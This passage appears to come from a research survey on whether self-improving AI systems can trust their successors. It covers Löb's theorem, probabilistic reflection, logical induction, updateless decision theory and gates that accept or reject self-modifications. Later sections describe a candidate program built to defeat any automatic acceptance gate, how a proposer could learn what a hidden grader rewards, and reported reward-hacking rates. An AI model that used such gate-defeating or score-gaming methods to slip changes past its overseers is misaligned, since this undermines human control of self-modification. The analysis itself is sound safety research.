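*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines the same difficulty in logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. Löb's argument applies to belief as well as proof if an agent can reason about self-referring sentences, believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes every theorem of its logic, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it does (positive introspection).

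The most common logics of belief and knowledge meet all these conditions once they allow self-reference. They also require that beliefs be consistent or that knowledge be true. Ahrenbach shows that under this combination, a rational agent that believes it does not believe contradictions would, by Löb's theorem, come to believe a contradiction.

Ahrenbach's two alternative logics drop positive introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. Both still require knowledge to be true and beliefs to be consistent. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes a claim must find it reasonable that it knows the claim is true, but it need not be confident that it does. In the weaker one, the agent's evidence only has to leave open the possibility that it knows the claim is true.

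This is a plausible picture of a person with limited evidence, but it is less useful to a builder in the tiling model, because the logics describe what agents believe and not how they build successors. More importantly, a designer can choose a logic of belief without positive introspection, but cannot remove the corresponding property from provability in Peano arithmetic, where it is a theorem. An offspring that acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic is therefore still subject to Löb's theorem, whatever the parent's logic of belief.

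Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Ahrenbach cites work by Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014) on programs that read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each of two copies of a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. The programs can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove that both cooperate, so they do. Neither has to certify that the other's reasoning is sound in general.

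### Notebooks, copies and shutdown

An agent that avoids both the Löbian obstacle and procrastination may still be unable to rely on itself in ordinary ways. *Vingean Reflection* gives three examples, including the notebook problem, in which an agent that is short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When the agent reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem but not that the theorem is true. Weaver's approach solves this problem because the agent may act on the fact that a proof existed.

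In the imitation problem, an agent facing a hard decision sees that an exact copy of itself has already worked out the same decision and acted. Copying the choice would save a lot of computation. An agent built on parametric polymorphism cannot copy it, because it trusts its copies only about later decisions, not the present one. Weaver's approach also fails, because the agent cannot tell through how many levels of indirection its copy established that the action was safe.

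One commenter on *Vingean Reflection* warned against making imitation too easy. If a perfect predictor told the agent that it was about to take some action, the agent might infer that the action is safe and take it for that reason, whatever the action was. The revised problem therefore requires the copy to have made its decision independently.

The third example is an agent that must prove its future self will remain safe. If it cannot, it may conclude that it should destroy itself. Waterfall agents can avoid this by building a slightly different successor, but they would then have to rewrite themselves every time they examined their own code. Parametric polymorphism lets an agent keep its code unchanged. Yudkowsky was not satisfied with this either, since the agent trusts its future self only because that self is in the future.

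### How much the obstacle matters

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the Löbian obstacle as a puzzle about what coherent reasoning requires, and their constructions only partly solved it. They did not expect it to stop anyone from building AI. MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

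Critics object that the model's central rule is unrealistic. Current AI agents are neural networks that act without proving anything about the results, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from training a successor. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend the model by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that an AI would probably use it whenever it needed to be very confident about a successor's program. They also point out that a method based on probabilities has its own procrastination paradox.

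The defence is stronger for some parts of a successor than for others. For example, a builder can prove, without assuming its own soundness, that a program accepts only valid proofs. The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues depends on such a checker, and people make the assumption that its proof system is sound. The Löbian obstacle arises when the machine has to make that assumption itself.

Programmers could get round this by telling the parent to build any successor that keeps the same axioms and proof checker. That would be enough for many routine updates. However, this special rule for near-copies of the parent would not cover a successor with a different design. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving AI might eventually want a very different design, such as one spread over many computers with no single part in charge.

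People, like the parent, can't prove that all of their own reasoning is sound. They trust Peano arithmetic because its axioms seem plainly true and more than a century of use has revealed no contradiction. An AI could trust its own axioms, and a successor that shared them, on similar grounds. Löb's theorem allows this, but it means the AI's confidence would have to rest on something other than a proof from those axioms.

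## Can a builder trust its successor without a proof?

People trust their own later judgement, and one another's, without proofs, because they think that someone who reasons well is probably right. A builder could trust its successor in the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in 2013, and two results from the same year suggested that such a builder might escape it.

### From proof to probability

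Stuart Armstrong asked what happens to Löb's theorem if "T proves A" becomes "the system gives A a probability of at least 1 − a", where a is a small number. The usual proof needs a system that, whenever it proves A, also proves that it has proved A. A probabilistic system falls slightly short of this. If it gives A a probability of at least 0.99, it may be sure only that the probability is above 0.989, or above any other number below 0.99. The usual proof fails because this gap can be as small as one likes but never zero.

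Löb's theorem itself also fails for belief. The system assigns "0 = 1" a probability of 0, and assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability is below one half. It can therefore prove "if I give '0 = 1' a probability of at least one half, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for belief, the system would have to accept that 0 = 1, but it doesn't have to. Peano arithmetic can't prove the matching statement, "if I prove '0 = 1', then 0 = 1", because it can't rule out that it proves 0 = 1.

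An agent of this kind can trust an identical copy of itself to within any margin it chooses. In principle it could allow an error of 0.0005 for its first successor, half as much for the next, and so on, so the errors would never total more than 0.001. The chain could go on forever without its members' reasoning getting weaker.

All this assumes that a system can know its own probabilities fairly well, which self-reference makes doubtful. Let S be the sentence "the probability of S is less than 0.3". A system that knew it gave S a probability of 0.29 would know that S is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it knew it gave S exactly 0.3, it would know that S is false and should give it 0.

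Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that the contradiction disappears if the system knows its own probabilities to any degree of precision but never exactly. They require that if the probability of A lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does. The system can then give S a probability of exactly 0.3. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is slightly below 0.3.

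Their proof shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way to compute one. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the 2013 announcement of the result, therefore warned that the Löbian obstacle was still unresolved. Removing it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent that uses it to modify itself. A commenter on the announcement objected that the paper does not show that the system's language can define these probabilities, and that the principle has little force unless it can.

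*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that giving up Löb's theorem also removes a way for agents to cooperate. Programs that act on proofs can use the theorem to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents that rely on probabilities can't. The post explores the Payor Lemma as a possible replacement, since this related result allows similar cooperation without Löb's theorem.

### Beliefs that improve with time

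In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a theory of probabilistic belief that a computer could in principle carry out. It covers questions that have a definite answer nobody has worked out yet, such as whether some distant digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the agent could only give the claim that the digit is a 7 a probability of 0 or 1.

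A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day. Garrabrant and colleagues define it by imagining a market in which each probability is the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a tenth of the digits in a sequence are 7s, but the program kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader could sell one share for every digit and make an average profit of 10 cents per share, with no limit on the total. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price these shares at about 10 cents, unless it finds a better way to predict the digits.

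Logical induction requires only that beliefs be hard to exploit, which is a weaker standard than the usual one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that philosophers often call beliefs irrational if a bookmaker could offer bets that the believer would accept and be sure to lose. But a bookmaker who has worked out more mathematics than the believer can always offer such bets.

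The market also produces a kind of self-trust. Let Pₙ(A) be the probability that the program gives A on day n, and let m be a later day. In the long run, and approximately,

Pₙ(A | Pₘ(A) > p) ≥ p.

The program already gives A a probability of at least about 0.9, conditional on its later probability for A being above 0.9. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy shares cheaply and sell them back when the price rose. The program can therefore trust a later version of itself without being able to predict the reasoning that will change its probabilities.

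The guarantee does not cover any particular early day, when the beliefs can be almost anything. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. More importantly for a builder, the result covers only one program's later beliefs, not a successor with a different design or what a successor will do with beliefs the builder trusts.

### Why a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself

An agent can agree with everything its successor will believe and still want the successor to choose differently. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

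An agent following causal decision theory judges an action by what it will cause. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so taking both boxes brings an extra 1,000 dollars either way. But agents who take both boxes average 11,000 dollars, while those who take only the closed box average 990,000.

Now suppose that a causal decision theorist hears about the problem a day before the predictor examines it. The agent can still affect what goes into the closed box. If it rewrites itself into an agent that will take one box, it causes the predictor to expect this and gains $979,000 on average. An agent that follows causal decision theory would therefore choose to replace that theory, so it is not reflectively stable. The rewritten agent would still behave rather strangely. It would take one box from any predictor that examined it after the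 rewrite, but both boxes from a predictor that had examined it the week before, because the rewrite could not have affected that prediction.

Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it indicates about the world. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking only the large box, since doing so is a sign that the box holds a million dollars. It does worse in a variant that *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) discusses, in which both boxes are open and a perfect predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent would leave the small box alone on seeing the large one empty. An agent that sees an empty large box gains nothing by leaving the small one, so both evidential and causal decision theory recommend taking it. The predictor therefore leaves the large box empty for an agent that follows either theory, but fills it for one that would leave the small box.

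Some philosophers reply that these answer different questions, one about the best action in a situation and one about the best policy to have. Demski disagrees, arguing that an agent consists of many decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not make those decisions work against one another. A builder does not need to settle this dispute, because it is deciding what kind of agent to create and so faces the question about policies.

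### The counterfactual mugging

A simple game of chance can also make agents that update on what they see want to rewrite themselves. In the counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars on average, and being one that refuses is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses 10 dollars, so causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse. If they had known about the game before the toss, they would have wanted to turn themselves into agents that pay.

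The later agent has the same utility function as the earlier one and has correctly learned how the coin landed, but from the earlier agent's point of view, it behaves as if it no longer cared about the tails case. Everitt and colleagues' theorem that realistic agents keep their goals does not rule this out, because the environment in their model responds only to what an agent does, while Omega responds to what the agent would have done.

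### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed a way around such problems in 2009. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Vladimir Nesov as a co-inventor. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. It pays Omega the 10 dollars because paying is part of the policy that was worth 45 dollars. Such an agent should not need the precommitment devices that people use, since it already acts as if it had made every worthwhile commitment in advance.

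An updateless agent can still use new information. It may well decide in advance to let a later action depend on what it learns, as the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* notes. For example, it can adopt a policy of carrying an umbrella only on wet days.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time. It chooses the response with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. This can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that twice chooses between a red and a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability g, pressing green is worth 10g and pressing red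 is worth 5(1 − g). It presses red whenever g is below one third, even though pressing green both times would earn more.

Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. It compares "green both times" directly with "red both times" and picks green.

### Two theorems about trust

*Understanding Trust* defines one agent as trusting another, which may be its own later self, if the first would not prefer to modify the second when it has the chance. Whether this holds depends on which modifications are possible. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones in this sense, where the possible modifications include ones that would remove the property. The same definition can describe people who trust an AI system, or a corrigible AI system that is content to let people make their own decisions.

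Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's rewards and penalties may depend on its behaviour but not on how it arrives at that behaviour. For example, a fair world could have a penalty for walking east, but not for running on a particular kind of chip. They make this assumption because no agent could be sure of tiling in a world where it was penalised for staying the same.

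Their first theorem states that in a fair world, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. For any such policy, there is another that produces exactly the same outward behaviour without any modification. Where the first policy has the agent rewrite its code, the second has it go through the same visible motions and then act as the rewritten agent would have. By fairness, the two policies are equally good.

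The proof is correct but has little bearing on trust. An agent using UDT 1.1 makes every future choice in a single calculation, so no earlier self has to rely on a later self's judgement. A builder can't plan every action of a more capable successor in this way.

The second theorem is about UDT 1.0, which leaves later choices to later reasoning. The theorem needs an extra assumption about coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in it must look at least as good, on its own, as the action the agent would take. An agent that keeps pressing the red button violates this assumption, because pressing green both times is the better policy but pressing green looks worse at each step.

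Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers to modify itself after some observation. As before, another policy has the same outward behaviour without the modification, and by fairness it is equally good overall. By the coordination assumption, the action this other policy takes after that observation must look at least as good as the modification. This contradicts the supposition, so UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

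### What the assumptions leave out

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result too, because the agent's trust in itself rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it makes good decisions, rather than on knowledge of how it decides. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) had called the stability of updateless agents only a conjecture, and a commenter replied that it was probably false, because the agent that acts later is making a different decision from the agent that acted earlier. The two might therefore evaluate the same action differently. The coordination assumption sets this objection aside by ruling out the conflicts that could result.

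A third theorem makes the agent reason about itself. It knows that its later choice will be whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, but not what that choice will be. Each modification can force only one other choice and can't trigger further modifications. The proof compares forcing a choice with leaving it alone:

1. Forcing a particular later choice is worth the same as acting normally when the later choice was going to be that one anyway.
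2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present and a later choice.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to a search for the best combination.
4. It is certain that its own decision rule will pick the same later choice as that search.
5. It therefore expects to gain nothing by forcing the choice.

The third line assumes that the agent can accurately estimate the value of a choice it cannot yet identify, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A builder would rarely have such accurate expectations about a more capable successor. The agent also has to make estimates about its own estimates, so a full version of the theorem would need something like Christiano's theory or logical induction.

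Learning causes a further difficulty, because the expected utility of an action is undefined if the agent is certain it won't take that action. Calculating it would mean conditioning on an event with probability zero. One remedy is exploration, where the agent occasionally tries actions at random. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* found that exploration breaks its argument for tiling. An agent that knows its successor will sometimes act at random can't count on it to choose the best action, and so may want to remove the randomness.

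### The price of ignoring what one has learned

An updateless agent keeps acting on its prior, no matter how much it learns later. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagines that Omega asks for 100 dollars every week based on the same coin toss. An updateless agent keeps paying forever to benefit a world where the coin landed the other way. If Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin, the agent may keep paying to benefit a world that is mathematically impossible.

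In a chain of successors, the first system probably knows much less than the later ones. If its early beliefs are poor, an updateless successor could waste its greater knowledge on plans based on them. Demski notes in *Coherent Care* that causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's present beliefs, whereas an updateless agent must also get a prior from somewhere.

The agent does not always have to disregard what it learns. Demski and colleagues describe a version of the mugging in which Omega's coin is biased by an unknown amount, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega asks only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, being an agent that pays is worth 100(1 − p) − 10p, where p is the probability of heads given the tosses, so UDT 1.1 pays when p is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses that the agent might have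 seen, UDT 1.1 pays regardless of which tosses it saw, because the coin is fair on average.

UDT 1.1 thus uses the evidence when that is the better policy. Demski and colleagues would like an agent with limited computing power to treat its own calculations the same way, relying on them unless it has a good reason not to. They do not yet know how to build such an agent, and it isn't even clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

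### Trust between two learners

Demski has since loosened one of the restrictions. *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its later reasoning. This is closer to the situation of a physical machine, which might damage itself while doing something else, though Demski calls the improvement incremental.

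According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, the search for a perfect decision theory now has lower priority in Demski's work. His newer model represents the progress of human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and he uses it to study when the first should trust the second. This addresses a gap in the 2016 result, which was about a single program and its own later beliefs.

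In *What Comes with Cheap Math*, Demski (2026) reports early results from this work with Anson Berns. They adapt philosophers' criterion for deferring to an expert, which is roughly that you would rather let the expert choose than make the choice yourself. Demski looked mainly for ways to meet the criterion, and Berns for reasons proposed methods fail.

They did much of the mathematics with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had it check the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The checks confirm that the conclusions follow from the stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe real AI systems. Demski several times found large gaps between Claude's explanations and what the Lean proofs established. The mathematical model also leaves out the problems that motivated updateless decision theory, so it does not generalize the 2025 theorems. Its agents take both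 boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it ignores self-fulfilling predictions.

### Keeping the learning procedure fixed

Much of this difficulty would disappear if a system never changed the way it learns. Some researchers would rather keep the learning procedure fixed and let the system improve only through what it learns, as AlphaZero did when it became far better at chess under an unchanged training program. People would have to justify the procedure only once, from outside, and the system would never need to endorse a new way of reasoning. Weaver similarly suggested that a machine might change only some parts of its code. If the procedure were general enough, the system could still improve a great deal.

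A fixed training procedure does not guarantee a harmless result. It might produce a network that plans, has goals of its own, and sees a reason to build a different system. Designers who don't understand what the procedure produces can't rule this out by showing that the training code is unchanged. They might show that the procedure gives good results in the long run, but a powerful system could act long before then.

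The approach also gives up the gains from better learning algorithms, so a developer that fixed its learning procedure permanently would fall behind one that did not, unless the procedure was already very good. If the developer allowed occasional changes, it would again have to decide which ones to trust.

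## Can a gate decide which successors to accept?

Anyone who lets a system change itself needs a gate to accept or reject each change. A gate can require a proof that the change is an improvement, or it can test the changed system and compare scores. Ideally, it would accept every improvement and nothing else. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic gate can do this for all possible programs.

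### A gate that demands a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. When the search finds a rewrite with a valid proof, the machine makes it, even if it replaces the proof searcher.

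The machine has to prove that switching now has higher expected utility than leaving its code alone, which lets the search continue and perhaps find something better. Suppose one rewrite is worth 100, but waiting is worth 140 because the search will probably soon find a better one. The machine then can't prove that switching is better, so it waits. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", provided the axioms are consistent. "Optimal" here is relative to what the existing searcher would otherwise have found.

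The machine doesn't need to calculate exact utilities. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new code. It can also change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument.

However, the machine must ignore every improvement that it can't prove from its axioms in the time available. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists. But engineers constantly test and adopt changes that they can't prove are improvements.

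### A gate that runs tests

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proofs with tests. They argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice for most AI systems. For example, a tool for running tests that was designed for one setting can confuse a coding agent in another, even though such a tool might seem certain to help.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes, but the program does. Each round has four steps:

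1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents attempt 200 in all.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

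After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system had discovered better editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had not used, raising its SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent.

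The archive's lenient entry rule admitted two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent that scored lower than their own parents. A gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder. When they had the original agent write every change, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better than the original at improving agents.

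The system could not change its own rules for testing agents and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits something important, such as safety, selection could make the resulting faults worse over successive generations.

### Higher scores and stricter tests

Later systems score higher, though differences in models and tasks make direct comparisons unreliable. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a rise from 17 to 53 per cent for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, and a score of 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares several attempts before editing its code, including attempts by agents from other lines of descent. The system's score rose from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8 to 93.2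 per cent on 60 Polyglot tasks. Its simple starting agent already scored well above the best agent from 2025, so much of the progress since then came from better language models.

A higher score on one test may not carry over to another. In the same study, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent on Polyglot, but the resulting agent scored 13.3 per cent on the harder SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.7 per cent for the starting agent. That drop could be a difference of only one or two tasks, so it is stronger evidence that the gain did not transfer than that the agent lost ability.

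Chance alone can also produce an apparent improvement. Suppose 99 agents are equally good and each has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The luckiest agent would probably solve about 66 per cent. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proposes a gate that requires a gain to exceed a set margin on separate data. The gate also caps the successors' capacity, roughly the range of patterns they can fit. The paper proves that without some cap on capacity, a system can lose the guarantee that it will learn reliably given enough data from any source.

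*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves an agent that does AI research tasks. The agent sees one score as it works, but the gate uses a second, hidden score, calculated from data that the agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget, so none can score higher just by using more resources. In eight days the gate accepted 7 of 99 proposals, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

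The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. Reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving the intended aim, fell from 55 to 32 per cent on another set of tasks, although the gate had not selected for this. The results were too noisy to show whether the improved agent was any better at improving other agents, which a chain of successors requires.

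### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Moser and colleagues asked whether any gate could avoid all mistakes. They call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They also require the gate to always reach a decision. To keep the argument simple, they give a program a true score of 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

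Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so accepting it was an error. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is better than p, so rejecting it was an error.

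The program q needs access to its own code to run the gate on itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The argument works only if the gate halts on q, because otherwise q would never get past step 1. A gate that ran forever on q would avoid both mistakes, but it would never give an answer.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. The candidate acts like the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate's decision to make that decision wrong.

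A gate also cannot, in general, find one improvement in a list of proposals, which is an easier task than judging every proposal correctly. Suppose the list contains one candidate followed by endless copies of p. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate picks it, which makes it worthless, and 1 otherwise, which makes it the only improvement on the list. The gate fails even if it can read the code that generates the list.

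### Randomness, secrecy, memory and human judges

A gate that tosses coins is subject to the same limit, even though the candidate can't know in advance what it will decide. Suppose such a gate always reached a decision and had at most a one-third chance of being wrong about any proposal. As with a chain of successors that tosses coins, a program without coins could compute the gate's more likely answer and return it. That program would never be wrong, which the theorem has already shown to be impossible.

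Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to write the candidate on purpose, but the candidate still exists, so the gate is not right about every program. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time, because each decision reveals something about the gate. AIDE² hides the grade from the agent under test, but the agent proposing rewrites sees the grades of all earlier versions and could gradually learn what the gate rewards.

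A gate with memory can change its behaviour from one proposal to the next. But at any given moment, the gate together with its current memory is an ordinary program, so some candidate defeats it, and a different candidate does once the memory changes.

The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that uses a person's judgement, because Moser and colleagues do not treat people as programs that always halt. They see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the loop. People could still judge badly, because they have limited time and can be misled. And if some program could reproduce a person's verdicts on every proposal, the theorem would apply to those verdicts too. But a person, unlike a gate that only compares scores, can notice that a test has stopped measuring what its designers cared about.

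### A guarantee for the measured score

Limiting time and the number of proposals restores a guarantee. Suppose the gate runs each program for at most 1,000 steps and considers at most 50 proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within 1,000 steps. Because the gate can run every candidate, it accepts only changes that improve this measured score, and it always finds an improvement if there is one among the 50 proposals.

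The troublesome candidate now runs out of time and scores 0, because it has to run the gate, which spends up to 1,000 steps on each program it examines. The limits don't have to be fixed numbers, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts testing.

A guarantee about the measured score does not extend to the true score. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of updates that a perfect tester would accept. An agent might have ten tasks, each with a time limit. At first it gets every task right but always finishes too late, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but makes it fail another completely.

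| Updates accepted | Right and on time (measured score) | Right but late | Wrong | All right answers (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each raises the measured score by 1, but each also lowers the true score by 1. Nobody in the example is trying to cheat, and no program refers to itself.

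According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), many current systems accept a change if one overall score improves or if the model judges the change useful. The paper's system accepts a change only if it fixes the failures that prompted it and does no worse on held-out tasks. But in the ten-task example, even a rule against worsening any task's measured result would accept every update, because the tasks the agent loses were already counted as failures.

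A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest using a quick test for each update and occasionally running one with a longer limit. They leave open how fast the two scores could diverge if the proposer adapted to that schedule. Their example is artificial, and a late answer may be worthless in some jobs. But the same kind of loss can occur in anything a test doesn't measure, such as the security of an agent's code.

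Another response is to improve the test as the agents improve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), one evaluator grades all the agents for a period, and then a better evaluator can replace it. Candidate evaluators compete on a fixed set of examples whose correct verdicts are known. When the evaluator changes, the system discards every score that depended on the old one. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, adding an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests raised the best agent's score from 75.0 to 82.1 per cent.

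The same project revealed a bias that a fixed evaluator would have kept. A reviewer of scientific papers accepted AI-written papers between 1.42 and 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known verdicts 80 per cent of the time. This corrected a fault that people had noticed, but the system would not have detected a fault that the fixed examples did not expose and the researchers had not noticed.

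### What a proof-checking gate must miss

A gate that accepts only changes with valid proofs never accepts a false improvement if its axioms are sound, but it misses infinitely many real ones. For example, suppose q is a program that immediately outputs 1. Replacing a program p with q is an improvement exactly when p never outputs 1, perhaps because it runs forever.

Suppose the gate would accept some proof for every such p. We could then find out whether any given program ever outputs 1 by running it while going through all possible proofs one by one. Eventually, either the program would output 1 or we would find a proof that it never will. This would solve a problem as hard as the halting problem, which no program can do, so the gate must miss some improvements. It must in fact miss infinitely many, because we could add any finite number to the gate as a list of exceptions and get the same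 contradiction.

In these cases, the new program obviously works, and the hard part is proving that the old one never will. In practice, an engineer would not wait for such a proof before replacing a program that had produced nothing for a week.

### Changes that carry proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that self-modifying systems should have to supply a proof with each change. Some programming languages let a program change the interpreter that runs it. Such programs are hard to reason about because the meaning of their code can change while they run. Amin thinks this difficulty is now manageable because proof checkers have become practical at scale and language models can propose a change along with its proof. People need to trust only the small checker, whether the proposal comes from a person, a language model or an automated search.

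One of Amin's examples is an interpreter that can change how it applies functions. A proposed change makes it multiply when a number appears where a function should be, so applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24. Adding 1 and 2 still gives 3. The change comes with a proof that it extends the language without altering what existing programs do, so the gate accepts it. The gate refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The system can also change the gate's criteria, but only if another gate one level up approves.

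These proofs show that a change preserves a property, which is often easier than proving that the change is an improvement. The rule in this example would reject even a change that corrected a wrong answer, because the correction would alter an existing result. A builder might therefore use proofs to protect a few essential properties and use tests to check whether the successor is more capable. As with the Airlock, people would vouch for the checker's axioms, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle.

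### How much the worst case matters

One objection to the impossibility theorems is that ordinary proposals are nothing like a program that consults the gate and does the opposite. Schmidhuber made a similar point in 2003 about Rice's theorem, which concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems describe the worst case. The theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates, and several of the systems described above found changes that also helped on new tasks.

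I think this reply refutes the claim that gates are useless, but it doesn't show that they are reliable. Neither the biased paper reviewer nor the ten-task example involves such a contrived program. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) also finds a severe limit without self-reference. In its model, the gate classifies a change as safe or unsafe based on some of the change's features. Safe and unsafe changes partly look alike, so a stricter gate rejects more of both.

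Suppose safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on the best available measure, and the gate will face a million proposals. To keep the expected number of unsafe acceptances to at most one, the gate must accept each unsafe change with a probability of at most one in a million. Even the best such gate would then accept only about 87 in a million safe changes. A gate that could prove half of the safe changes to be safe would accept about 500,000 in a million, and no unsafe ones.

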